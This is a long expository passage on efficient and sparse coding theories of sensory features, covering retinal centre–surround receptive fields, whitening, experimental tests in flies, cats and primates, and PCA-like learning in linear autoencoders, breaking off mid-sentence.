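# Efficient and sparse coding objectives as explanations of learned features

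## What does it mean to explain a feature by an objective?

Efficient coding is the hypothesis in neuroscience that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural inputs as their noise and limited energy allow. Sparse coding, a related idea, describes each input as a sum of a few elements drawn from a larger learned set. Researchers use both to explain why a neuron, or a unit in an artificial network, responds to one pattern in its input rather than another. They typically choose an objective, a quantity they suppose evolution or learning maximises or minimises, and optimise it on natural data such as photographs. They then check whether the resulting features resemble those in the brain or the network.

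Much of the interest in such explanations comes from vision, where brains and trained models have similar features. Cats and monkeys have neurons called simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Each simple cell fires for an edge or bar at a particular position and tilt, and the pattern it responds to is usually described by a Gabor function, a sinusoidal grating under a Gaussian window. Image classifiers trained only to predict the right label tend to learn similar oriented patterns in their first layer. A program that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996 learned them too, using no labels or neural recordings, when its only task was to reconstruct patches of photographs from a few active elements. Either these systems share something important (the statistics of photographs are the obvious candidate), or oriented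 filters arise so easily that the similarity means little.

### Filters and dictionary elements

The word "feature" has two meanings here. One is a neuron's receptive field, the pattern of input that raises or lowers its response. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes the usual model of a receptive field, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a threshold so that the response cannot go negative. The weights form a linear filter, which can be drawn as a picture that is bright where light excites the cell and dark where light suppresses it. The model is an approximation, and even in the retina it breaks down for some cells when the stimuli are natural scenes.

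A dictionary element, unlike a filter, is the pattern that a unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. For example, a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) can be rebuilt from the dictionary elements (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second unit must have activity x₂, because only its element reaches the second pixel. The first unit must then supply what is missing from the first pixel, x₁ − x₂. The first unit therefore has the dictionary element (1, 0), which adds light only to the first pixel, but the filter (1, −1), which takes the difference between the two pixels. A unit's dictionary element and filter are the same when the dictionary elements are at right angles to each other and of unit length, but otherwise they generally differ. The 1996 program learned dictionary elements, whereas an electrode in V1 measures something closer to a filter, so comparing them requires converting one into the other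 first.

### Why images are redundant

Efficient coding starts from the redundancy of raw sensory input, which information theory can measure. A message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rare messages carry more. The average over all messages is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. A channel with N distinguishable symbols has a capacity of C = log₂ N bits per symbol, and the entropy per symbol reaches C only if all symbols are equally common and independent of each other. Redundancy is the unused fraction of capacity, 1 − H/C.

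*Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) uses written English to illustrate two ways of wasting capacity. Twenty-six letters and a space could carry about 4.75 bits per character. Some letters are much more common than others, which reduces this to 4.03 bits. Letters also depend on their neighbours (after a T, an H is much more likely than a Q), and Claude Shannon estimated that including this dependence reduces the figure to about 1.4 bits. Unequal use of letters therefore wastes about 15 per cent of the capacity, and dependence between letters wastes another 55 per cent.

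Photographs resemble English in this respect. Two neighbouring pixels usually fall on the same surface, so the value of one is a good guess at the value of the other. The power spectrum measures this similarity. Any image is a sum of gratings, from coarse to fine, and the power spectrum gives their strength at each spatial frequency f. Independent pixels would give a flat spectrum. Field (1987) found that power in natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², so a grating twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. This steep fall is equivalent to the similarity of neighbouring pixels, because the spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlations between pairs of points.

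Natural images also have statistical structure beyond pairwise correlations. When Ruderman and Bialek passed them through a small local filter, the histogram of its outputs was close to exponential over nearly four orders of magnitude in probability. Pairwise correlations alone would suggest a Gaussian distribution, but large outputs, though rare, were far more common than a Gaussian with the same variance would produce.

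### Attneave's guessing game and Barlow's code

The psychologist Fred Attneave (1954) based a claim about perception on redundancy. *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* describes a guessing game that uses a picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk. The picture has three flat colours and is divided into 80 columns and 50 rows. The player guesses the colour of each cell in turn until the guess is right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people who played made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated that the picture contained 34 to 156 bits of information out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5 per cent redundant.

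The percentage comes from a very simple drawing and would not carry over to a photograph. The errors clustered at contours, especially at their corners, because elsewhere cells could be predicted from earlier ones. Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to describe the input more compactly than the receptors do. A compact description would mostly describe edges. This gives some reason to expect neurons tuned to edges, but the argument does not derive a particular receptive field.

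The physiologist Horace Barlow brought the idea to nerve cells. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, compared the study of sensory relays, the stations where one set of nerve fibres hands signals to the next, to the study of a wing by someone who does not know that birds fly. He considered that relays might detect a few key stimuli, such as the small moving objects at which a frog snaps, or that they might regulate the flow of signals to suit the needs of other parts of the nervous system. He gave most space to a third possibility, that relays recode messages so as to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. (Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he thought he had put too much weight on compression.)

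His smallest example has two fibres coming in, A and B, and two going out, X and Y. In each time step a fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs. Barlow's rule is to give the commonest input the cheapest output, silence, and the rarest input the most expensive one, both fibres firing. Some illustrative frequencies make the effect visible:

| Input | Share of the time | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
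|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 80% | 0 | neither | 0 |
| A alone | 10% | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| A and B | 9% | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses per step drops from 0.29 to 0.21, and no information is lost, because each input pattern still has its own output. X fires when exactly one of A and B is active, so it detects a *difference* between the two inputs. Nobody designed it to do this. It does so because of how often each input pattern occurs and the penalty on impulses, and this is the sort of thing people mean when they explain a feature by an objective.

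### The parts of the explanation

Virgili and Marre list four things that any efficient coding theory has to specify, and Barlow's toy relay already has all of them. There is an objective (preserve the information) and a constraint or cost (impulses). There is a stimulus ensemble, the collection of inputs over which one averages, which here is the column of percentages. And there is a family of permitted encoders, in this case the 24 reversible ways to match four inputs with four outputs. In general form, with x for a stimulus, p(x) for the ensemble, f for the encoder and θ for its adjustable parameters:

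$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[\,U(f(x|\theta)) - C(f(x|\theta))\,\big]$$

U is the objective and C is the cost. Depending on the problem, C may include the energy spent on impulses or a penalty for using too many units. Noise enters through the encoder and limits what any choice of θ can achieve.

The "arg max" in the formula adds a fifth assumption, that evolution or learning reaches the optimum or gets near it. With 24 codes, one can check by hand, but three fibres in and three out allow 40,320 reversible codes, and four in and four out allow about 21 trillion. Barlow recognised this and supposed that genes, chance and engineering difficulty narrow the choice before experience plays any part. Virgili and Marre warn of a related problem in large models, where an objective with many parameters can have several optima and the real retina may not be at any of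 them.

A feature can depend on the inputs, the permitted encoders and the noise as well as the objective, so it is easy to give the objective too much credit. In Barlow's example, the unit that detects "A or B but not both" disappears if the rule stays the same but fibres A and B each fire independently a tenth of the time. Silence is then the most common input and both fibres firing together is the rarest, so the code that requires the least firing simply passes the signals through. The detector also disappears if the original frequencies are kept but only linear filters with a threshold are allowed, because no single unit of that kind can compute it. Noise matters too, because, as Atick points out, redundancy lets a receiver tell signal from noise, so a noisy system does better to keep some redundancy.

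The stimulus ensemble is probably the easiest part to take for granted, since "natural images" are often photographs taken by people. A mouse sees the same scene through different optics, from a different height, and with different eye movements.

### A neuron that matches its surroundings

A simple case involves one neuron and one variable. Large monopolar cells sit just behind the photoreceptors in a fly's compound eye and respond to contrast, the brightness of a point relative to the average around it. Each cell has a limited range of distinguishable responses. A cell that is too sensitive reaches its maximum response at moderate contrasts and cannot distinguish them from strong ones, while a cell that is not sensitive enough responds to most inputs near the middle of its range and rarely uses the ends.

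Suppose the cell has four distinguishable levels, and a badly placed response curve uses them 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the time. The most common level contributes about 0.36 bits to the entropy of the output and each of the others about 0.33, for a total of 1.36 bits. The same four levels would carry 2 bits if the cell used them equally. To achieve this, the boundaries between levels have to move so that a quarter of the contrasts the cell meets fall into each level.

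With a continuous range of responses the same reasoning gives an exact curve. Let P(c) be the probability density of contrast c and g(c) the response. A steep stretch of curve spreads a small range of contrasts over many response levels, so equal use requires the slope of g to be proportional to P(c). Adding up the slopes from the lowest possible contrast, −1, gives

$$g(c) = g_{max} \int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\,dc'$$

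The predicted response curve is the cumulative distribution of contrasts, so the response to a contrast, as a fraction of the maximum, equals the share of contrasts in the world that lie below it. Most contrasts are small, as *Natural images and contrast encoding in bipolar cells in the retina*, a study of salamanders, found across 65 scenes. The curve should therefore be steep in the middle, where contrasts are small, and flatten towards both ends.

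Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this on flies. He measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation and computed their cumulative distribution. He then recorded the cells' responses to sudden steps of light up or down from a steady background, and these lay close to the cumulative distribution curve. The match is persuasive because the curve's shape came from the natural scenes and could not be adjusted to fit the neuron. The derivation assumes that noise is negligible, which is reasonable in bright light.

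### Sufficient, or the actual cause?

Laughlin's result supports the claim that maximising information, given a limited response range and the measured contrasts, is *sufficient* to produce the fly's response curve. This claim is about a model, and anyone with the contrast data can check it. It is a further, historical claim that the fly has this curve *because* it improves information transmission. That claim requires that selection or learning pushed the cell towards better transmission, and that the curve would have been different under some other pressure.

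Showing that an objective is sufficient to produce a feature doesn't establish that it is the right explanation, because other objectives may produce nearly the same feature. Suppose the fly needs to minimise the average squared error of a contrast estimate based on the response. With small, constant noise in the response, the error at each contrast is inversely proportional to the square of the slope. Minimising the average error over a fixed response range makes the slope proportional to the cube root of P(c). This also gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the most common contrast, but the two curves differ at rarer contrasts. Where a contrast is one-eighth as probable as the most common one, the information curve has an eighth of its maximum slope and the squared-error curve has half. Good data could distinguish the curves if both were plotted against the measurements, but the comparison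 that Atick reproduces includes only the information curve.

A better test is to change the ensemble of inputs and check whether the response changes as the objective predicts. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) cites such a result for H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. Brenner and colleagues reported in 2000 that H1's response range stretches or shrinks with the spread of the velocities it receives, and that this scaling maximises information transmission. The result is hard to reconcile with the possibility, which Barlow thought worth keeping in mind, that sensory relays are accidents of development and only pass signals on. It is weaker evidence that H1 maximises information in particular, because a response curve that minimised squared error would also stretch with its inputs.

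Laughlin's cell is also an easy case because its response curve depends on a single variable, so the curve can only correct the unequal use of levels. In the English example, unequal use accounted for the smaller share of the waste. To remove the dependence between neighbouring points, a neuron has to combine signals from several of them, so the prediction is a receptive field rather than a curve.

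## Why do retinal cells have a centre and an opposing surround?

Retinal ganglion cells are the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Many of them have a receptive field with two parts, a small round centre and a wider surround with the opposite effect. Light on the centre of an ON cell raises its firing rate, while light on the surround lowers it. An OFF cell responds the other way round. Uniform light across the whole field has little effect on either kind, because the effects of centre and surround nearly cancel.

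*What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992) explains the centre and opposing surround as a way to reduce the redundancy between neighbouring points in an image. Because of this redundancy, the surround gives a good estimate of the centre, and subtracting that estimate leaves the part that the surround does not predict. The paper argues that the retina makes its outputs as statistically independent as it can, as a first step towards the compact code that Barlow had proposed, and that noise in the input limits how independent they can be.

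### Flattening the spectrum

*Predicting Retinal Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* (2018), a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, starts from the information that a group of cells carries about an image, which is the entropy of their responses minus the entropy due to noise. If the choice of filter does not affect the noise entropy, the best filter makes the responses as varied as possible. Dependence between cells wastes capacity, so the cells should be independent. Exact independence is hard to achieve, so the slides use whitening instead, which makes the outputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. For Gaussian images, which have no structure beyond pairwise correlations, a linear whitening filter also makes the outputs independent.

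Suppose that every cell applies the same filter at a different position. The filter multiplies a grating of spatial frequency f by some gain D(f), and so multiplies its power by D(f)². If natural images have power S(f) at that frequency, the output has power D(f)²S(f). Uncorrelated outputs have a flat spectrum, so this product must be the same at every frequency:

$$D(f)^2\,S(f) = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(f) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{S(f)}}$$

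Power in natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², so the gain rises in proportion to f and is highest for the weakest gratings in the image.

Several objectives lead to this filter. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2016) lists predictive coding (sending only what the receiver could not predict), redundancy reduction, information maximisation, and a method for compressing data into fewer channels. Evidence that the retina whitens its input would therefore support all of them about equally.

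### Adding noise

A pure whitening filter works badly when the input is noisy. If the signal has power S = 100/f², in arbitrary units, and the noise has power N = 1 at every frequency, then the signal power at f = 20 is only 0.25. The filter has a gain of 2 at that frequency, so its output has signal power 1 and noise power 4.

The solution is to clean the input before whitening it. The linear filter that recovers a signal from noise with the smallest average squared error, the Wiener filter, has gain S/(S + N). This is close to 1 where signal dominates and close to 0 where noise does. Multiplying it by the whitening gain gives

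$$D(f) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{S}{S+N} = \frac{\sqrt{S}}{S+N}$$

| f | S = 100/f² | Gain, no noise | Gain, N = 1 | Gain, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

With little noise the filter is band-pass, meaning that it favours intermediate frequencies and weakens both coarser and finer gratings. With a lot of noise it is low-pass over this range, so the coarsest gratings get through best. The gain peaks where signal and noise have equal power, and this point moves towards coarser gratings as noise grows. (With a pure 1/f² spectrum there is always a peak somewhere, here at f = 1 for N = 100. The slides use a spectrum that levels off at coarse scales, and once the noise exceeds that ceiling the filter is low-pass all the way down.)

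A band-pass filter needs a surround. Its gain for even illumination, which is a grating with f = 0, equals the sum of its weights, so the gain is low only if negative weights offset the positive ones. For example, a cell that weights three adjacent pixels by −0.4, 1 and −0.4 has a response of 10 to a spot of brightness 10 on the middle pixel, but only 2 when all three pixels have that brightness. A low-pass filter doesn't need negative weights, because it averages over an area.

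Even in theory, the combined filter does not whiten completely. The signal power in its output is (S/(S + N))², which for N = 1 is 0.98 at f = 1, 0.64 at f = 5, and 0.04 at f = 20. Finding that ganglion cells transmit little fine detail is therefore consistent with the theory. Strong leftover correlations at coarse scales in bright light, where signal far exceeds noise, would be harder to explain.

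### What fixes the filter's shape

The gains specify how much of each grating goes into the filter, but not where its bright bars lie. If every grating has a bright bar at the same point, the gratings reinforce one another there and largely cancel elsewhere, which produces a compact spot with a surround. If the gratings are shifted at random relative to one another, they produce a texture with no visible centre that spreads over the whole image and whitens exactly as well. A filter with one bright half and one dark half could also have the same gains. The University of Edinburgh slides obtain a centre and surround by choosing the solution that is local and rotationally symmetric. They also assume that all cells share one filter.

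Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of “whitening” explain the center-surround properties*, found in a simulation that whitening is not enough to explain the centre and surround of ganglion cells. They also distinguished two claims that are both called whitening. Decorrelation concerns how similar the responses of different cells are. Response equalisation says that cells with receptive fields of different sizes should give the same average response to natural scenes. It explains the relative gain of different cells and fitted published data well, but two neighbouring cells can have equal average responses and still be highly correlated. To explain the basic linear properties of P-type ganglion cells, a common type in primates, they suggested three constraints: decorrelation, response equalisation and a limit on wiring. A limit on wiring would favour connections to nearby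 photoreceptors, which would give a reason for the locality that the derivation otherwise has to assume.

### Dim light

Photons arrive at random, and the variance of the photon count equals its mean. If the light dims a hundredfold, signal power falls by a factor of 10,000 but noise power only by a factor of 100. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls a hundredfold, which is the difference between the N = 1 and N = 100 columns of the table. The theory predicts that ganglion cells lose their surrounds in dim light and average over neighbouring points.

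The University of Edinburgh slides report that this agrees with measurements of human vision by Van Nes and Bouman in 1967. Atick and Redlich also calculated contrast sensitivity curves for different light levels and compared them with psychophysical data. At coarse scales, the theory gives approximately Weber's law, in which the smallest visible change in brightness grows in proportion to the background brightness. At fine scales, it gives the De Vries–Rose law, in which that change grows with the square root of the background brightness, as random fluctuations in photon number do.

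This is better evidence than a match at a single light level, because one formula covers the whole range. But it mostly supports the noise-suppressing half of the formula, since a Wiener filter alone would also average over neighbours in dim light. That filter would still do some averaging in bright light and would never produce a surround, so the evidence for whitening has to come from how the cells behave in bright light.

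### ON cells, OFF cells and mosaics

The linear theory allows negative outputs, but a firing rate cannot go below zero. A single cell could signal both increases and decreases in light by raising or lowering its firing rate from a moderate baseline, but this would take many impulses. An ON cell, which responds to increases, and an OFF cell, which responds to decreases, can carry the same signal with fewer impulses because each stays nearly silent otherwise. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) included a penalty on firing in a model of noisy neurons with a linear filter and a nonlinear output, and derived ON and OFF types from it.

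In *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, Jun, Field and Pearson (2021) trained a model of this sort with 100 units on small patches of natural images. Each unit had its own filter, gain and threshold, with noise both before and after the nonlinearity. Training maximised the information the firing rates carried about the images while holding each unit's average rate fixed to account for the energy that impulses use. The filters started as random noise and developed centres and surrounds, with some units becoming ON and others OFF. The receptive fields of each type tiled the image in a nearly hexagonal grid, called a mosaic.

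The model had no symmetry constraint, so the centre and surround came from the objective, the images and the noise. Jun and colleagues pushed the filters to be compact for part of the training, but they then removed this pressure and confirmed that it had not altered the final shapes. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian images that had the same pairwise correlations, centre–surround filters did not appear. This result complicates Atick and Redlich's original derivation, which uses only pairwise correlations and adds locality and symmetry by hand. In the model, statistics beyond pairwise correlations seem to produce the locality and symmetry.

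The model also predicts how the two mosaics should be positioned relative to each other. With little noise in the output, the best arrangement places each ON cell on top of an OFF cell. With more noise, the best arrangement staggers the mosaics, so that ON cells lie in the gaps between OFF cells. The switch is abrupt and results from the cells' thresholds. An ON and an OFF cell at the same point almost never fire together, but if they are slightly apart, an edge can excite both, and their signals then overlap. As output noise increases, the optimal thresholds rise, since it is more efficient to reserve impulses for strong stimuli. Nearby ON and OFF cells then rarely fire together even when they are some distance apart, so staggering them samples more places without adding redundancy. Extreme image patches, such as those that are nearly all black or contain a sharp edge, also raise the optimal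 thresholds. When Jun and colleagues removed such patches from the training set, the switch occurred at a higher noise level, and adding extra ones lowered that level.

The same group had earlier found staggered mosaics in real retinas among ON and OFF cells that encode similar features, although most anatomical studies had found the mosaics to be independent of each other. Jun and colleagues conclude that the retina may be optimised for dim or low-contrast conditions. The agreement between model and retina is suggestive, but the model produces both staggered and aligned mosaics within the range of noise levels they consider physiological, so aligned mosaics would also have fitted it at some setting. Staggering also adds little information, about 4 per cent by their estimate, compared with about 20 per cent for having a surround.

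### Is the output flat over time?

Natural scenes are redundant in time as well as space, because the light reaching a cell now resembles the light that reached it a moment ago. At low spatial frequencies, power in time-varying scenes also falls as one over the square of the temporal frequency. *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (Dan, Atick and Reid, 1996) tested whether the visual system removes this redundancy by the time signals reach the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the retina and V1. The researchers showed long movies, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from single neurons for 20 to 60 minutes each.

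Between 3 and 15 Hz, the responses of 51 neurons to movies had nearly flat spectra, with an average deviation of about 10 per cent. The power of a 1/f² input varies 25-fold over this range, so the cells flattened it substantially. When the input was flickering white noise, which already has a flat spectrum, the output spectra of 75 neurons sloped upwards and deviated from flatness by about 51 per cent. The flat response to movies therefore came from a match between the cells and natural input, as the theory predicts. Below 3 Hz the spectra were not flat, probably because the cells' responses last less than 200 milliseconds and so cannot cancel slower changes. The departure from flatness above 15 Hz may reflect the noise limit.

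Dan and colleagues also showed that linear filtering explains most of the effect. Each neuron's filter, measured with white noise, predicted its response to short movies almost as well as half of the repeated recordings predicted the other half. They studied only X-cells, which sum light approximately linearly, because the theory was about those cells. They examined how each cell's signal changed over time, so the experiment does not show whether neighbouring cells duplicate one another's signals, which is the redundancy a surround is supposed to remove.

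### Do neighbouring cells duplicate one another?

Abbasi-Asl and colleagues compared correlations between the firing rates of 152 ganglion cells from salamander retina with correlations between pixels in a seven-minute movie of leaves and branches in the wind. The firing rates were less correlated than pixels the same distance apart, as earlier studies had found, but significant correlations remained.

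Abbasi-Asl and colleagues then tested whether the population's spectrum was flat. Any set of correlated signals can be broken down into uncorrelated components with different variances, but in a perfectly whitened output the variances are all equal. Plotting the variances of the output components against those of the movie's components should therefore give a slope of 0. When they paired the components by rank, largest with largest, the slope was 1.09, which suggests no flattening. When they paired components that rose and fell together over time, the slope was 0.08, close to complete flattening. The lower figure is based on only 31 pairs that passed a significance test, and 12 of those involved one of the movie's 31 strongest components. They concluded that the output is partly flattened and that whitening alone cannot fully explain the cells. Because the slope depends so heavily on how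 the components are matched, the correlations between cells are the more reliable result.

The salamander movie had no eye movements. In life, the eyes jump several times a second, and each jump changes the whole retinal image. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) simulated eye movements by moving photographs along gaze paths recorded from marmosets, which are small monkeys. They showed these moving images to isolated marmoset retinas and identified ON and OFF versions of two cell types: midget cells, which have small receptive fields, and parasol cells, which have larger ones.

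Decorrelation varied widely across the four cell types. Neighbouring OFF midget cells were strongly decorrelated, as the theory predicts. Pairs of ON parasol cells were almost as correlated as the image pixels, and OFF parasol and ON midget cells fell in between. In nearby pairs of parasol cells, more than 20 per cent of the information in one cell could duplicate information in the other. All four types had low redundancy under white noise, so recordings made only with such artificial stimuli would not have revealed the redundancy among parasol cells.

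Karamanlis and colleagues found that the most correlated cell type, ON parasol cells, also responded most reliably when they repeated the same video. If the redundancy were there to counter noise, as a defender of efficient coding might argue, one would expect the most correlated cells to be the least reliable. Karamanlis and colleagues leave open the possibility that correlations among parasol cells help to correct noise in midget cells, but they doubt it because the two types send their signals along different pathways.

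They attribute the correlations to how parasol cells combine light. Each cell receives input from many smaller subunits, probably the bipolar cells one step earlier in the retina, and a subunit passes on its signal only when it exceeds a threshold. A linear cell, which simply adds up the light in its receptive field, averages out fine bright and dark detail. The same detail excites a parasol cell because the thresholds stop the bright and dark parts from cancelling. When the gaze lands on a textured area, many parasol cells, both ON and OFF, fire at once. Linear–nonlinear models, which apply a threshold only after adding everything up, failed to reproduce this dependence on detail. In mice, Karamanlis and colleagues found a similar range of cell types, from strongly correlated to strongly decorrelated.

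The result mainly undermines the assumption that retinal cells are linear filters and the claim that decorrelation is a goal for the retina as a whole. The prediction still holds well for OFF midget cells. The surround still plays some of its supposed role in reducing correlations, since models without a strong enough surround overestimated the correlations between cells, and adding one brought the estimates close to the measured values. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that the correlated firing may help signal particular features, such as local contrast. That would be a different objective from general information transmission, and their data do not test it.

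### Does the surround do the whitening?

If surrounds exist to whiten natural scenes, a surround should be less useful when the cell's input is already white. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 172 marmoset ganglion cells from two retinas: 51 OFF midget cells, 69 OFF parasol cells, 36 ON parasol cells and a mixed group of 16 "large OFF" cells. The researchers showed each retina white noise and then a natural movie with simulated eye movements, and fitted a separate receptive field model to each cell's responses to each stimulus.

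All four cell types had stronger surrounds under the natural movie than under white noise. The theory also predicts larger centres under the movie, because as detail gets finer, the signal drops below the background noise sooner in natural scenes than in white noise. Only the midget cells showed this, though the other types may already have centres large enough to filter out fine detail. The movie was 25 per cent dimmer than the white noise, but dimmer light tends to weaken surrounds, so brightness cannot explain the stronger surrounds. The direction of the changes agrees quite well with efficient coding.

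Real surrounds whiten the movie far less than the size of the cells' receptive fields would allow. Vystrčilová and colleagues passed the movie through the fitted filters and measured how much flatter its spatial spectrum became, at whichever relevant frequency showed the greatest flattening. For ON parasol cells, the filters fitted to white noise flattened the spectrum by 3 per cent and those fitted to the movie by 10 per cent (their discussion gives 5 and 13 per cent). The effect was negligible for the other three cell types. An artificial filter designed to whiten, with a receptive field of the same size, flattened the spectrum by 88 per cent. The study had no third stimulus on which to compare the two sets of filters, so part of the difference between them could come from how well each stimulus reveals a surround.

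These results contrast oddly with those of Karamanlis and colleagues. ON parasol cells have the filters that whiten most, but their responses to natural gaze shifts are the most correlated, while the least correlated responses come from OFF midget cells, whose filters hardly whiten. A cell's linear filter is evidently a poor guide to how redundant its output is, which weakens any argument that goes directly from the shape of a receptive field to efficient coding.

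Other mechanisms, such as the threshold for firing, could still make the output efficient. If two cells receive similar inputs but fire only at the peaks, small differences between the inputs often determine which cell fires. The University of Edinburgh slides cite a 2012 study by Pitkow and Meister in which the threshold contributed more to decorrelation than the surround did. Redundancy may also fall before signals reach the ganglion cells, since *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* reports that neighbouring cones respond to light in slightly different ways. Vystrčilová and colleagues suggest that small eye movements could also help, but the parasol cells remained correlated when Karamanlis and colleagues used videos that included real eye movements.

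The surround might also use the correlations between neighbouring points to stabilise a measurement of contrast. Turner, Schwartz and Rieke (2018), in *Receptive field center-surround interactions mediate context-dependent spatial contrast encoding in the retina*, found that in OFF parasol cells of macaque monkeys, activity in the surround changes how linearly the centre adds up light. Because centre and surround usually have similar brightness in natural scenes, this keeps the cell's sensitivity to fine detail fairly steady as the local light level changes.

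## Why does keeping the most variance not fix individual features?

Whitening alone did not determine the shape of a retinal filter, so theorists added locality and symmetry. An even simpler objective, compressing data while losing as little variance as possible, also leaves individual features undetermined. Principal component analysis (PCA) meets this objective by finding the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most and keeping the first few. A small neural network can preserve just as much variance without any of its units aligning with those directions. For photographs, the directions themselves look little like receptive fields in V1.

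### The linear autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In the linear version, an encoder matrix W₁ turns an input x of m numbers into a code h = W₁x of only k numbers, and a decoder matrix W₂ turns the code back into a reconstruction. The rows of W₁ are the units' filters, and the columns of W₂ are their dictionary elements. For n inputs with an average of zero, training minimises the mean squared error:

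$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - W_2 W_1 x_i \rVert^2$$

Now take any invertible k × k matrix C, and multiply the code by C and the decoder by its inverse. The reconstruction becomes

$$(W_2 C^{-1})(C W_1)x = W_2 (C^{-1}C) W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the loss. Since C can rotate, stretch or blend the units' filters, the loss doesn't favor one set of filters over another.

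Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that the loss determines a unique optimal product W₂W₁ if the variances along the principal directions are all different. This product projects each input orthogonally onto the k-dimensional subspace with the most variance. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, so the loss has no other local minima.

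Suppose the data have variances of 4, 2 and 0.1 along three uncorrelated directions x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the code has two units. The best code keeps the plane of x₁ and x₂ and loses 0.1. These three codes all do so:

| Code | Variances of the units | Correlation | Dictionary elements | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4, 2 | 0 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 3, 3 | 0.33 | (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0.1 |
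| x₁ and x₁ + x₂ | 4, 6 | 0.82 | (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Choosing the wrong plane is much worse. Dropping x₂ instead of x₃ gives a saddle point with an error of 2, and dropping x₁ gives one with an error of 4.

Baldi and Hornik expected C to look rather random after training. They thought this was the main reason the connection with PCA had not been obvious in earlier simulations, where the hidden units seemed to contribute about equally. What each of those units detected would have depended partly on the random initial weights.

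### Learning one component, then several

Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. For a neuron with weights w and output y = w·x, this means adding γyx to the weights after each input, where γ is a small learning rate. On its own this rule makes the weights grow without limit. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, rescaled the weights to length 1 after each step and showed that, for small γ, the result is approximately

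$$\Delta w = \gamma\, y\,(x - y w)$$

The term yw is the neuron's own reconstruction of the input, so the weights change in proportion to what the reconstruction misses.

The weight vector w has a component aᵢ along the i-th principal direction, which has variance λᵢ. On average, each aᵢ grows at a rate of λᵢ minus a term that is the same for all components. The ratio aᵢ/a₁ therefore changes at the rate λᵢ − λ₁, which is negative for every direction except the first. In the example, a₂/a₁ shrinks as e⁻²ᵗ and a₃/a₁ as e⁻³·⁹ᵗ. The weights end up pointing along the direction of greatest variance, with either sign. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) relates Oja's rule to gradient descent on a one-unit autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share their weights.

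A single unit has no others to mix with, so the trouble starts with the second. If several units each follow Oja's rule independently, they all learn the same component. Oja (1989), in *Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces*, extended the rule to a layer of units. In the extended rule, every unit learns from what the whole layer fails to reconstruct. With the units' weights as the rows of a matrix W,

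$$\Delta W = \gamma\,(y x^\top - y y^\top W)$$

The layer finds the principal subspace but not the individual principal components. Rotating the initial weights rotates the outputs and every later update by the same amount, so the learning rule does not favour any particular axes within that subspace.

Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, solved this by numbering the units. Each unit learns from what remains of the input after subtracting its own reconstruction and those of the units before it. The only change to the equation above is to set the entries of yyᵀ above the diagonal to zero. The first unit then follows Oja's original rule and finds x₁. This leaves variances of 2 and 0.1, so the second unit finds x₂. Sanger used this argument, one unit at a time, to prove that the weights converge to the principal components in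 order of variance from almost any random start, provided the learning rate falls slowly to zero.

The data determine the principal components, but the units align with them only because Sanger numbered the units. Ordering does not improve the reconstruction, but it can help when dividing a limited number of bits among the outputs. Sanger compressed 8 × 8 blocks of a photograph from 512 bits each to 23 bits, spread over eight outputs. He could give five bits to each of the two outputs with the most variance and only two or three to each of the rest. The hidden units of an ordinary autoencoder tend to have similar variances, so dividing the bits unequally would help little.

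### What different penalties remove

Kunin and colleagues started from a surprising claim. A 2018 paper by Plaut had reported that the principal directions could be read from the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder, which the invariance under C seems to rule out. When they looked at the code, they found that training had included weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

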